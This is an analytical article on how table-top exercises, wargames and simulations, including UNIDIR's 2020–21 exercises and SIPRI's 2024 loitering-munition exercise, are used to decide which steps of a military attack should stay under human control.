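# Using scenarios and wargames to decide which targeting tasks stay with humans

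## Targeting steps, degrees of human control and kinds of exercise

A military attack involves finding the target, confirming what it is, judging the danger to civilians, releasing the weapon and checking the result. Machines can already do some of this work, and since 2014 governments have argued in expert meetings at the United Nations over how much of it a person must keep doing. The argument tends to stay abstract. One way to make it more concrete is to describe a particular attack, change its circumstances, and ask soldiers, lawyers and engineers which tasks they would hand to a machine in each version. Militaries, research institutes and treaty negotiators now do this with scenario exercises, wargames and simulator experiments.

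### The steps of an attack

Take an invented strike. A truck-mounted rocket launcher has been firing from farmland near a village, and a commander sends an armed drone to destroy it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) divides such a mission into five steps, which Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, define in terms that fit the launcher easily:

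- **Find.** The drone flies to the farmland and searches for the launcher, using earlier intelligence and whatever its own sensors pick up.
- **Fix and track.** Sensors establish what the vehicle is (militaries call this positive identification), follow it, and watch its surroundings. From above, a truck loaded with irrigation pipes might pass for a launcher.
- **Target.** These are the last checks before firing. Do the orders and the law allow this attack, and what is the risk to the village?
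- **Engage.** The drone releases its weapon, or someone suspends or cancels the attack.
- **Assess.** A person or a program judges whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether to attack again.

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that forces would soon be able to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The sequence grew out of that phrase, with "engage" and "assess" added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Armed forces still differ over the details. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy ties positive identification to the fix step in strikes on short notice and adds an "exploit" step before "assess". Designers therefore have to specify which tasks belong to each step. Otherwise two participants can give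 different answers about "target" only because they have different tasks in mind.

### Decisions made before the drone takes off

All of this happens late. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, a study that draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases. The search for the launcher and the shot itself fall in phase five. By then other people have settled a good deal:

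- **Rules of engagement** set the circumstances in which forces may use force, and how much. They can be stricter than the law but never looser.
- **Target approval** follows weeks or months of analysis in a planned campaign. Staff check the intelligence, test each target against the campaign's aims and the law, and present it to a commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it.
- **The collateral damage estimate** predicts the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property from an attack. Planners make it when they match a weapon to the target, and it informs the commander's decision.

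Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, mapped these decisions across the levels of command. Their chart is shaped like an iceberg, with the political decision to intervene at the bottom and the mission itself as the visible tip. The Spanish edition, UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), reproduces it in full. One item near the bottom of the chart is a casualty threshold, the number of civilian deaths beyond which a commander must ask a higher authority for permission. The threshold only determines who has to approve the attack; it is not a legal limit.

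Ekelhof concludes that debates about autonomous weapons treat "selecting the target" as something the weapon does in its last minutes, whereas in a planned campaign most of the selecting happens on paper, and intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work. In an exercise that opens with a drone hunting an approved launcher, that work is already done. UNIDIR deliberately treated it as done in its 2020 and 2021 table-top exercises, to leave more time for the mission itself.

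### Four levels of control

For each step, Persi Paoli and colleagues offer four possible levels of human involvement:

- **Full direct control:** the operator does the task and the system has no autonomy in it.
- **Human in the loop:** the system does the task but needs a person to approve specific actions.
- **Human on the loop:** the system does the task while a person supervises and can correct or stop it.
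- **Human off the loop:** the system does the task with no supervision or intervention.

In-the-loop and on-the-loop systems differ in practice when the operator does nothing. An in-the-loop system waits, while an on-the-loop system proceeds, so a distracted or overloaded supervisor in effect approves the action.

The level belongs to the step and not to the weapon as a whole. The drone in the example might work like this:

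| Step | Level of control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Off the loop | The drone flies its search pattern with nobody watching |
| Fix and track | On the loop | Software identifies and follows the truck; an operator watches the video and can correct it |
| Target | Full direct control | An officer checks the orders, the village and the position of friendly troops |
| Engage | In the loop | The drone lines up the shot and waits for approval |
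| Assess | In the loop | Software proposes "destroyed"; an analyst confirms or rejects it |

Whether this drone is "autonomous" depends on the step. The table could also change in mid-flight. If the enemy jams the radio link, humans can no longer approve or supervise, and the drone must either hold its fire or go on alone, depending on what its designers and commanders chose beforehand. Some weapons are built to switch between human and automatic control. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). Ekelhof notes that Patriot, the Phalanx naval gun and Israel's Iron Dome have long been able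 to carry out every step on their own, from searching and tracking to firing and assessing, against threats such as incoming missiles.

### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without further human action. It need not contain artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. It does need a target profile, which *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, defines as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A person approves the profile, and the system then determines whether a particular object, such as a truck, fits it.

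A decision-support system analyses data and gives the result to a person who formally decides. In the launcher case, it might flag the truck in hours of video, forecast where it will fire from next, or put it at the top of a target list with a suggested munition. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between these systems and autonomous weapons. First, autonomous weapons act only during the mission, while decision-support systems can shape almost any phase of the targeting cycle, including drawing up target lists. Second, their mistakes lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the pipe truck for a launcher fires on it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

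It is hard to know how much protection that person provides. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag, which is known as automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias together can turn the decider into a passive approver, so that the software is in effect an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it.

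The pace of recent operations lends some support to these worries. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces used AI in operations against Iran to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages roughly one target every three minutes. We can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams may have worked in parallel and much of the preparation may have happened earlier. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the process and AI controlling it. The Patriot example suggests that the same machine can do either, depending on its settings and its operator.

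### What a decider has to know

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to both kinds of system. Three of its principles are directly relevant to the launcher.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The decider has to know what the vehicle is, who is using it and for what.

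*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The decider must estimate who will be within reach of the explosion at impact. They also need to know how much destroying this launcher today would help the operation, which the drone's cameras cannot show.

The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. So whoever decides on the attack must know the alternatives, such as a smaller warhead, a later strike or another look at the target, and whether anything has changed since the approval.

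Deciders rarely gather these facts themselves. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, identifies the same three judgements as points where they depend on intelligence analysts. The facts also don't settle the answer. *The law of targeting’s mechanisation and objectivisation*, a study of how AI affects the rules, observes that many of them are open-textured and depend heavily on context. Two competent lawyers may therefore disagree about the same scenario without either being mistaken, which makes any exercise that counts their votes harder to interpret. HCSS (2025), a strategic studies centre in The Hague, fears that decision-support tools will reduce proportionality to arithmetic and push aside the commander's own reasoning.

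The checks also recur, because UNIDIR attaches a legal task to every step of the mission. If a school bus stops beside the launcher during tracking, for example, the decider may need to make a new assessment and may have to suspend the attack. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, and Blanchard and Bruun are concerned that this assessment may no longer hold when the weapon strikes.

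### Four circumstances to vary

Exercise designers call a circumstance they change between scenarios a factor, and each value it takes a variant. Four factors matter most here, and they need definitions because the everyday words for them are imprecise.

**Environment** means the conditions around the attack: the terrain, the presence of civilians and civilian buildings, and the state of communications between the weapon and its operators. Blanchard and Bruun would also include how well people know the place in advance, and how cluttered and changeable it is. A designer who moves the launcher from an open field with a good radio link to a crowded town with a jammed one changes the terrain, the civilian presence and the communications at once. If participants then demand more human control, nobody can tell which change persuaded them.

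**Timing** covers two separate intervals. The first is the time available to decide, from when the information reaches the decider to the last moment a decision can make a difference. The second is the lead time between the decision and its effect. If a launcher will drive off in four minutes, the decider is rushed but has fresh information. An officer who spends all morning deciding whether to approve a drone that will circle for six hours and strike whatever fits its profile has ample time to think, but the officer's picture of the village may be six hours old at impact. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) treats this as characteristic of autonomous weapons, whose users do not set the specific time and place where force will be applied.

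Militaries use the terms deliberate and dynamic targeting for the first interval. Deliberate targeting leaves time to put the target into a plan, and dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* says it is a mistake to assume that mobile targets always belong in the second group. This warning is useful for designers because "dynamic" refers to the time available for planning, not to whether the target can move.

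**Location** means the positions of the target, the weapon and the decider. The target may be fixed or mobile, and the attacker may or may not know where it is. The weapon's distance from the target affects how long it takes to arrive. The decider may be in a trench within sight of the launcher or in an office on another continent, which changes their information, exposure to danger and dependence on the radio link. To separate location from environment, a designer can move the decider and leave the farmland and the village unchanged.

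**Number** is how many people decide, and whether they do so independently. A decider is a person with authority to approve, change or stop the action. Advisers do not count. A NATO targeting board can include many lawyers and specialists, but only the commander decides. Deciders are independent if each examines the evidence and reaches a judgement before hearing the others. As an invented example, suppose two officers each miss a false identification one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second officer always follows the first, both miss it one time in ten, the same rate as one officer alone. For two officers looking at the same software recommendation, the rate will probably be somewhere in between. The scenario must also state whether one objection is enough to stop the strike.

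### What each kind of exercise can observe

A *scenario exercise* collects the opinions of experts, who read about the launcher and say which level of control they would accept at each step. When organisers run it in set steps around a table or online, it is called a table-top exercise. The United Nations' *Facilitator’s Guidance for Conducting the CARANA Table-Top Exercise (TTX)* (2025), written for training military observers, describes this as an informal discussion of hypothetical scenarios. A scenario exercise is cheap, it can bring together people from many countries, and participants explain their reasons. But participants do not make the decisions under time pressure, so a lawyer may say that a person must approve the shot without having had to approve one within four minutes.

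*A wargame* records the choices players make, usually against an opponent, when each decision affects what happens next. For example, a player with a drone may insist on human approval in the first round, lose two convoys to the opponent's launcher, and switch to automatic fire in the second. The opponent may respond by parking the launcher beside a school. Because each game unfolds differently, organisers have trouble isolating what caused a given choice.

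*A simulator experiment* records performance. Participants at a console work through a series of trucks. The experimenters know which ones are launchers, so they can count errors and measure reaction times, with and without a software recommendation, or with one operator and with two. They can also measure how often an operator catches the software's mistakes, but someone must still judge whether that rate is good enough to justify leaving the task to the operator and the software.

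*A computer simulation* has no human participants and produces model output. A program can run the strike ten thousand times and count how often the launcher escapes when approval takes thirty seconds or three minutes. The result depends on the program's assumptions, including how quickly and accurately the simulated operator responds. If those assumptions are guesses, more runs make the result more precise but not more reliable.

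## The UN institute's table-top exercises of 2020 and 2021

The five steps and four levels of control in the launcher example come from six table-top exercises that UNIDIR ran between September 2020 and June 2021, each for a different region. In total, 198 experts from 75 countries took part. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the others independently. The list at the back of the summary report by Persi Paoli and colleagues has only 71 countries. It includes the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India, but not China or Israel.

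UNIDIR wanted the exercises to help the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2020 and 2021 they had a mandate to produce recommendations by consensus. Most agreed that a person should have a larger role than the chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they had not agreed on what that role should be. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore examined the technical, military and legal consequences of giving a weapon some autonomy in each step of an attack, and which circumstances change how much human control an attack requires.

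### The iceberg and the part the designers kept

The exercises started from the iceberg chart by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, which has five layers. From the bottom up, they are:

- **Political.** Leaders decide that military intervention is necessary and set its aims.
- **Strategic.** Senior commanders turn those aims into military objectives. The rules of engagement, the permitted categories of target and the casualty threshold belong to this layer.
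- **Operational.** Staff analyse, check and rank individual targets, match weapons to them and estimate the collateral damage. A commander approves or rejects the result.
- **Tactical planning.** Planners work out the details of the mission and prepare for things going wrong, such as a loss of communications. They may also have to modify equipment for the conditions on the battlefield.
- **Tactical execution.** This is the visible tip, which runs from "find" to "assess".

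The chart gives a military explanation of each entry on the left and the legal considerations on the right. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli took the terms partly from Western doctrine, though they think the ideas apply more widely. They left out self-defence and direct contact between enemy forces, so the framework doesn't cover a patrol that returns fire in an ambush.

After a pilot run, the designers limited the exercises to tactical execution to allow more time for detailed discussion. They were developing a second set of exercises on the submerged layers when the summary report came out in 2021. UNIDIR's publication list from more than two years later (UNIDIR, 2023) includes the summary report but nothing on a second set.

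Because of this cut, an expert who chose "off the loop" for all five steps still assumed that people had approved the target, chosen the weapon and set the rules.

### Four scenarios in a land war

All four scenarios take place on land, in a war between two states. Persi Paoli and colleagues built them from different combinations of these circumstances:

- The target is fixed or mobile.
- The target has people in it or does not ("inhabited" or "uninhabited").
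- The attacker knows where the target is or does not.
- The risk of civilian casualties is low or high.
- The risk of damage to civilian or dual-use infrastructure is low or high. Dual-use infrastructure serves both civilians and the military, and some of the structures, such as housing, were on no-strike lists.

Five circumstances with two values each allow 32 scenarios, and the designers used four. They wanted to give experts something concrete to argue about and did not try to represent every kind of attack. They also warned against applying arguments from these scenarios to other contexts.

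Four scenarios can't separate the effects of five circumstances. The designers' list of circumstances also omits the time available to decide and the number of decision-makers.

Each expert chose a level of control for every step, first with no scenario and then for each of the four scenarios, making 25 choices in all. The first round let people without a military background get used to the steps, and it brought out general worries that the scenarios then tested. At the end, the experts rated how much various factors had influenced them, including the type of target, the terrain, the risk to civilians and to their own forces, and the reliability and predictability of the system.

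Everyone had to pick the "most suitable" level, but each profession interpreted the phrase differently. Technical experts judged what the technology could do at the time and in the near future, and assumed steady, incremental progress over the next five to ten years. Military experts judged whether autonomy would bring an advantage in that situation, and legal experts judged whether it would be lawful. Both groups started from the technical experts' view of what was feasible, to avoid judging unrealistic systems.

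An engineer who chose "off the loop" for the search and a lawyer who chose "in the loop" did not necessarily disagree. The engineer may have meant that a machine can search without help, while the lawyer may have meant that the law requires a person to approve what the machine does. Averaging the responses across professions therefore mixes answers to different questions.

### What the experts accepted at each step

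The experts objected least to autonomy in *find, fix and track*. Technical and military experts leaned towards a machine that works under supervision or alone. Legal experts preferred a person to approve the machine's actions in scenarios where civilians were at higher risk. Their caution makes sense because fixing a target includes positive identification, which UNIDIR describes in the iceberg chart as a fundamental requirement under the rules of engagement and the law. The summary report gives one joint result for finding, fixing and tracking, so we can't tell whether the experts were comfortable with a machine identifying the target or only with a machine looking for it.

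At the *target* step, which covers the final legal and risk checks, the answers depended on the danger to civilians. When the danger was higher, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while technical and military experts were also willing to consider a machine that does the checks and waits for approval. When it was lower, all three groups were open to looser control.

In most scenarios, the experts chose the strictest control for *Engage*. The exception was an attack on a target in a known location with little or no risk to civilians or their property, where their answers were spread almost evenly over the four levels. An even split would mean that about half still wanted a person to fire or approve the shot, and only about a quarter would have let the machine fire unsupervised.

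Experts' answers varied most on the *assess* step. Technical and legal experts clustered around full direct control and "in the loop", while military experts divided among the three levels that involve some autonomy. Answers may have varied because the step combines observing whether the launcher is on fire with deciding to attack again, which is a new decision to use force. An expert thinking of the first task could reasonably leave it to a machine and still refuse to hand over the second.

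Across the steps, few experts chose either full direct control or "off the loop". Most chose one of the two middle options, which kept a person involved in some way, although the scale's design, with two middle options between two extremes, may have encouraged this. No scenario was a clear case for allowing, or for forbidding, every degree of autonomy at every step. Persi Paoli and colleagues state that the experts did not reach consensus.

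### The reasons behind the scores

The designers used the scoring to start discussions and did not plan to collect statistically significant data. The experts' arguments are therefore arguably more useful than the scores.

Technical experts described the artificial intelligence of 2021 as brittle, meaning that it could fail on inputs only slightly different from those its developers had anticipated. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, in tasks where it was as reliable as armed forces required. Military experts thought autonomy offered advantages in speed, accuracy and use of resources. They also thought that armed forces had no incentive to deploy a weapon whose behaviour they could neither understand nor constrain.

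The legal experts thought that, depending on the circumstances, humans might keep "legal ownership" of an attack without performing every step themselves, if they approved the machine's actions or could veto them. This assumes that the operator and the weapon can communicate at all times.

That is a lot to assume in a war between states. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that road authorities can adapt signs and sensors to help self-driving cars, while an enemy will use jamming, false signals and camouflage to defeat an autonomous weapon. The two middle levels of control, which most experts preferred, are therefore the ones that jamming can remove.

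Military experts disagreed about how to respond to a lost communications link. Some valued autonomy because an autonomous weapon can carry on when the link fails. Others objected that a commander who has lost contact no longer knows what the weapon is doing and can't intervene. The legal experts wanted technical and military safeguards to keep the weapon from acting unlawfully. Military drones already have a routine for a lost link. The drone starts a countdown, flies to an agreed area if the link isn't restored, circles there, and finally returns to base or lands. A routine like this would keep an armed drone from firing without permission, but it would also give up the attack, which the experts who valued autonomy wanted the weapon to be able to continue.

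### Why one step depends on the others

The experts' choices also raised a difficulty for the method. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the autonomy that seems appropriate at one step may depend on how much autonomy the weapon has at earlier and later steps. Legal experts made the same point about what the law permits.

In the launcher strike, for example, software might find and identify the truck with nobody watching. The officer who makes the final checks would then have to rely on an identification that no person has verified, and would probably want the original video and time to study it. If an analyst has been watching the truck since it last fired, the officer can more safely leave some of those checks to software.

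The risk of leaving a task to a machine also depends on the steps that follow it. When a person examines the evidence before approving the shot, an unsupervised search that picks out the wrong truck may only waste time, but the same mistake can kill a civilian if the search feeds a weapon that fires by itself.

This causes trouble for anyone who wants to write a list of tasks that only humans may perform. To see the problem, reduce the attack to two tasks, identifying the target and firing. Suppose that a government's lawyers will accept any arrangement in which a person does at least one of them:

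| Who identifies the target | Who fires | Acceptable to the lawyers? |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Yes |
| Person | Machine | Yes |
| Machine | Person | Yes |
| Machine | Machine | No |

No list of human-only tasks can reproduce this table. The lawyers accept a machine identifying the target and a person firing, and they also accept the reverse. Putting identification on the list forbids the first arrangement, and putting firing on it forbids the second. An empty list allows a machine to do both, which the lawyers reject. The real exercise had five steps and four levels of control, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible arrangements. A rule that matched the experts' judgement would have to specify combinations of levels, and probably different combinations for different circumstances.

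A list still has practical advantages. Soldiers can remember it, and negotiators can fit it on a page. A government might give up some harmless arrangements in return for a rule that is hard to get around. The evidence that experts' answers about one step depend on other steps is also thin, since Persi Paoli and colleagues do not report how many experts changed an answer for this reason, or which steps they had in mind. The exercises give good reason to think that a list would be cruder than expert judgement, but negotiators could still decide that its advantages outweigh this drawback.

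Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) reach a similar view in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper for the treaty talks. They call the human element "distributed and context dependent", because a chain of people exercises it, from political leaders and developers to commanders and operators. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* goes further, arguing that agency emerges from the interaction between people and machines, so nobody can understand it by studying either alone. If that is right, even assigning one level of control to each step is a simplification, because two weapons with an operator "in the loop" may give their operators very different amounts of influence.

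Dependence also makes results for single steps hard to interpret. If half the experts let the machine identify the target and left firing to a person, while the other half did the reverse, the averages would suggest moderate human control at both steps, which nobody had chosen. To study dependence, a researcher would need each expert's five answers for each scenario, but the 2021 summary describes the scores only in words, step by step. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes an annex of data by region for a more recent table-top exercise, on procurement and assurance measures for military AI.

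### What the scenarios left out

Persi Paoli and colleagues restricted the exercises to physical weapons with a kinetic effect. They excluded cyber weapons, autonomous systems for surveillance and reconnaissance, and decision-support systems for planning. They also left out the political decision to acquire a weapon, as well as its development, testing and legal review.

The exercises give little basis for applying the "in the loop" answers to software that recommends targets, even though there too a machine proposes and a person approves. Decision-support systems do much of their work before the mission starts, in the layers of the iceberg that the designers left out of the exercises. The experts also judged only whether a person should have to approve an action, and did not test how well anyone would do so when facing a long queue of recommendations.

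The scenarios also contained no information about the attacker's own forces, the enemy's capabilities or the wider operation, which some experts regarded as key to their assessments. To judge the precautions in the launcher strike, an expert would want to know whether troops nearby could capture the launcher without endangering the village. The expert would also want to know whether the enemy can jam the drone, since jamming could make approval by radio unrealistic. Two experts who agreed about everything else might have given different scores because they filled these gaps with different assumptions. UNIDIR's later *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), deliberately omits forces, systems and doctrine so that users can add their own.

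### Whether the conclusion follows

Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that systems which perform every step outside any human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". That is a broad claim to base on four land scenarios and a scoring exercise that reached no consensus. Few experts chose "off the loop" across the steps, but some did. For attacks with a known location and little or no civilian risk, the nearly even split implies that a substantial minority would have let the weapon fire unsupervised.

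The claim about feasibility is too broad. Ekelhof had already pointed out that air-defence systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome can carry out every step on their own. An incoming missile is much easier to recognise than a launcher among farm trucks, so the experts may well have been right about the strikes in the exercise. Their view is also the part of the exercise most likely to be out of date, because they assumed incremental progress and were looking five to ten years ahead, a period that has now begun.

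The military experts' main argument against wanting fully autonomous weapons is about unpredictable behaviour. It would not count against a weapon that proved reliable, and some of the same experts wanted weapons that could operate without a link. Even if responsible armed forces don't want fully autonomous weapons, others might. Technical experts did not rule out that reckless actors, including armed groups, would put brittle AI into critical roles.

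The legal claim is the hardest to defend. Persi Paoli and colleagues include among their open questions whether the law reserves its evaluative judgements for natural persons or allows artificial agents to make them. If it allows artificial agents to do so, a fully autonomous attack could in principle be lawful. They may have meant only that the systems of 2021 could not comply in practice, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

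It is also somewhat unclear which systems the conclusion covers. In the scenarios, people had already approved the target and set the rules, even when the weapon carried out all five steps alone. By the logic of the iceberg, such an attack involves a good deal of human control. If the conclusion applies only to machines that also choose their own targets and rules, the experts never scored any of the machines it covers.

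The summary report hedges its conclusions with "we might conclude" and bases them on the discussions, which may have been more one-sided than the scores. Spazian and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the summary report, restate the finding with the words "in all likelihood", which fits the evidence better.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also conclude that autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible, desirable or permissible, depending on the context and on proper legal and operational safeguards. The results support this, but it is a weak claim, because a single acceptable use of autonomy would make it true. A pattern in the step-by-step findings would be more useful to negotiators. Higher civilian risk went with stricter control in the lawyers' answers on find, fix and track, in all three groups' answers on the target step, and in the overall answers on engage. Other circumstances changed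 between the scenarios too, so the exercises can't show that civilian risk was the cause. A designer could test this by keeping the target and the attacker's knowledge of its location the same and changing only the number of civilians nearby.

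## The Stockholm exercise on two loitering munitions

UNIDIR's experts chose how closely a person should be involved in each step of an attack. Researchers in Stockholm asked more broadly what else people can do to limit a weapon's effects, especially when nobody can supervise it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework for this in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, after a two-day workshop in June 2019. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran the project jointly with SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which used the framework in a scenario exercise in January 2024.

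### Who controls what, when and how

Boulanin and colleagues split the demand for "human control" into four questions: who, what, when and how.

The people in control are those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack, usually several people. They have to control the attack's consequences as well as the machine. Control can begin with the first study of a new weapon and continue through its design, purchase and deployment. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless emphasize the moment of use most. An engineer can program a drone to ignore buses, but can't know that a bus will stop beside the rocket launcher on the day of the strike.

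They also treat the attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, since anything nearby that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. On another reading of the law, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The earlier start is more demanding because an officer who launches a drone on a six-hour flight has to be reasonably certain about the effects of the whole flight before takeoff.

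For the "how", they describe three kinds of control measure:

- **Control over the weapon.** Users limit the types of target, the area, the flight time and the size of the explosion, or require the weapon to shut itself down if something goes wrong.
- **Control over the environment.** Users choose a place without civilians, or keep civilians out with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones.
- **Control through human–machine interaction.** Users supervise the weapon and can veto a shot or deactivate it.

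One kind of measure can partly make up for the lack of another. UNIDIR's experts had mostly preferred arrangements that depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In this framework, a commander who expects jamming could instead shorten the flight and restrict the weapon to targets that are hard to confuse with anything civilian. Boulanin and colleagues still expect most attacks to need all three kinds. Armies have long tried to control the environment around landmines with fences and signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

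The measures also spread decisions over several people and moments. A designer makes it possible to limit the flight time, a planner sets the limit for the mission, a commander activates the weapon and an operator watches it. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that one operator can watch the weapon, its targets and the surroundings at once. They cite a staffing formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's research on robots:

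people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

A team needs one person for each drone, one for each payload (something the drone carries, such as a weapon), and a safety officer. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people, and two such drones need five. A smaller team may miss errors, and a larger one coordinates badly. Sharing control can also leave each person feeling less responsible for the outcome.

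The 2019 workshop applied these ideas to fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of measures suits every situation. This finding is probably correct, but it doesn't help diplomats write a rule.

### Two invented weapons

SIPRI held its own exercise in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024 to help governments that want a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Bruun (2024) describes the design and results in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Earlier SIPRI research had found that governments struggle to name limits in the abstract because the right limits depend on the weapon and where it is used, so the designers described both in detail.

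The Stockholm exercise used two invented loitering munitions, flying weapons that circle over an area, look for a target and dive into it. Each could work under supervision but was mainly meant for areas where the enemy had cut communications, so nobody could intervene or cancel the attack after launch.

*Alpha-100* targets tanks and other armoured vehicles. It can search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour and carries up to 20 kilograms. Its armour-piercing warhead has a blast effect of only three metres. The software compares what its infrared cameras and laser sensors detect with a library of enemy vehicles, using fixed rules about shape, heat and height. It can't recognise people and hasn't been trained to identify civilian objects.

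*Beta-100* is designed to clear trenches by attacking people who are visibly armed and in uniform. It searches up to 15 square kilometres for up to 20 minutes, flies at up to 100 kilometres an hour and carries up to 1.5 kilograms. Its software uses deep learning, which means it learned patterns from large numbers of examples. These included saws, shovels and video cameras, so that it would not mistake them for weapons. It does not attack if it detects someone raising their hands in surrender, and it recognises medical, UN and press emblems with 88 per cent accuracy.

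Each weapon also had two variations:

| Version | Target | How it recognises the target | Accuracy in good conditions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks and armoured vehicles | Fixed rules | 85% | Combat zone, no civilians seen since the war began |
| Alpha variation 1 ("Alpha-500") | Tanks | Machine learning | 95% | Countryside between two villages |
| Alpha variation 2 | Also pick-up trucks with a gun turret | Machine learning, plus checks for both truck and turret | 88% | Highway normally used by civilians, none seen since the war began |
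| Beta-100 | Armed people in uniform | Deep learning | 85% | Mountain trenches, where medics and journalists may be present |
| Beta variation 1 | Named senior officers | Facial recognition | 85% | Cities |
| Beta variation 2 | Civilians taking part in the fighting | Weapon detection, posture and emotion recognition | 85% | No specific mission |

"Good conditions" means open, uncluttered ground and, for every figure except the 95 per cent one, clear weather in daylight. Bruun doesn't state the test conditions for the two Beta variations. Accuracy falls to 65 per cent for Alpha-100 in cluttered surroundings and for Beta-100 at night.

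These percentages are less useful to a commander than they seem, because the share of false targets also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose that a weapon is right 85 per cent of the time about tanks and about everything else. In an area with 20 tanks and nothing else, it finds 17 and misses 3. If the area also contains 100 tractors, it still finds 17 tanks but mistakes 15 tractors for tanks, so nearly half of the objects it selects for attack are tractors. The scenarios give one accuracy figure for each weapon, without separating missed tanks from false alarms. Some participants asked how the weapon would fail, and could accept a 15 per cent failure rate if a failed munition simply hit the ground without causing excessive harm.

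### A mock review, then limits for a mission

The exercise had two phases. The first imitated a weapons review, the check that governments make before they adopt a new weapon. A real review determines whether the law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances. In SIPRI's version, participants could also object on ethical, operational or policy grounds. On the answer sheet, they could mark the weapon as entirely permissible, permissible with limits, or off-limits, or say they needed to know more. Those who wanted limits or a ban marked their reasons.

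In the second phase, participants received a mission in which State A is defending a border area that State B has invaded. State A wants to send Alpha-100 against State B's tanks and, as the battle intensifies, Beta-100 into State B's trenches. The second answer sheet listed possible measures, such as limits on flight time, barriers to keep civilians out, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, under the three headings from 2020. For each measure, participants marked yes or no and gave details. They also explained why it was necessary, who could apply it, and how, when and where.

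Because the exercise fixed the tank, the terrain and the flight time, an expert who said "it depends on the context" had to say what it depended on. One might accept the weapon for 20 minutes but not for two hours, while another might refuse any weapon that nobody could recall. The sheets also required SIPRI's participants to say whether an objection was legal, ethical or operational. This improved on UNIDIR's scoring, in which lawyers, engineers and officers had each read "most suitable" in their own way.

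Bruun reports the answers as "most", "many" and "about half", without tallies from the sheets. This makes some results hard to reconcile. For example, most participants tolerated Alpha-100 flying for two hours with no radio link, yet many held that users must be able to cancel an attack until the last minute. These may have been different people, or some may have changed their minds between discussions.

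### From tanks to civilians who fight

The weapons' targets differ in how long their legal status lasts. International humanitarian law allows attacks on objects that are military by *nature*, such as tanks, and on objects that become military through their *use*, *location* or *purpose*, provided that attacking them brings a definite military advantage. The launcher in the earlier example is military by nature if a factory built it as a weapon. A farm truck with rocket tubes bolted to it is military by use, and could lose that status if it returned to farm work.

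*Tanks* were the least contested target. Most participants accepted Alpha-100 in the area free of civilians, because a tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target two hours after launch. To reduce mistakes, some would have allowed attacks only on large, stationary and important military objects, which would rule out most tanks in a battle because they tend to move. A few objected to attacking any vehicle with people inside, because they thought a machine should not harm people even indirectly. This objection is serious even though few raised it. If it is wrong for a machine to use sensor data to select a soldier to kill, it isn't obvious why that becomes acceptable when the soldier is in a tank.

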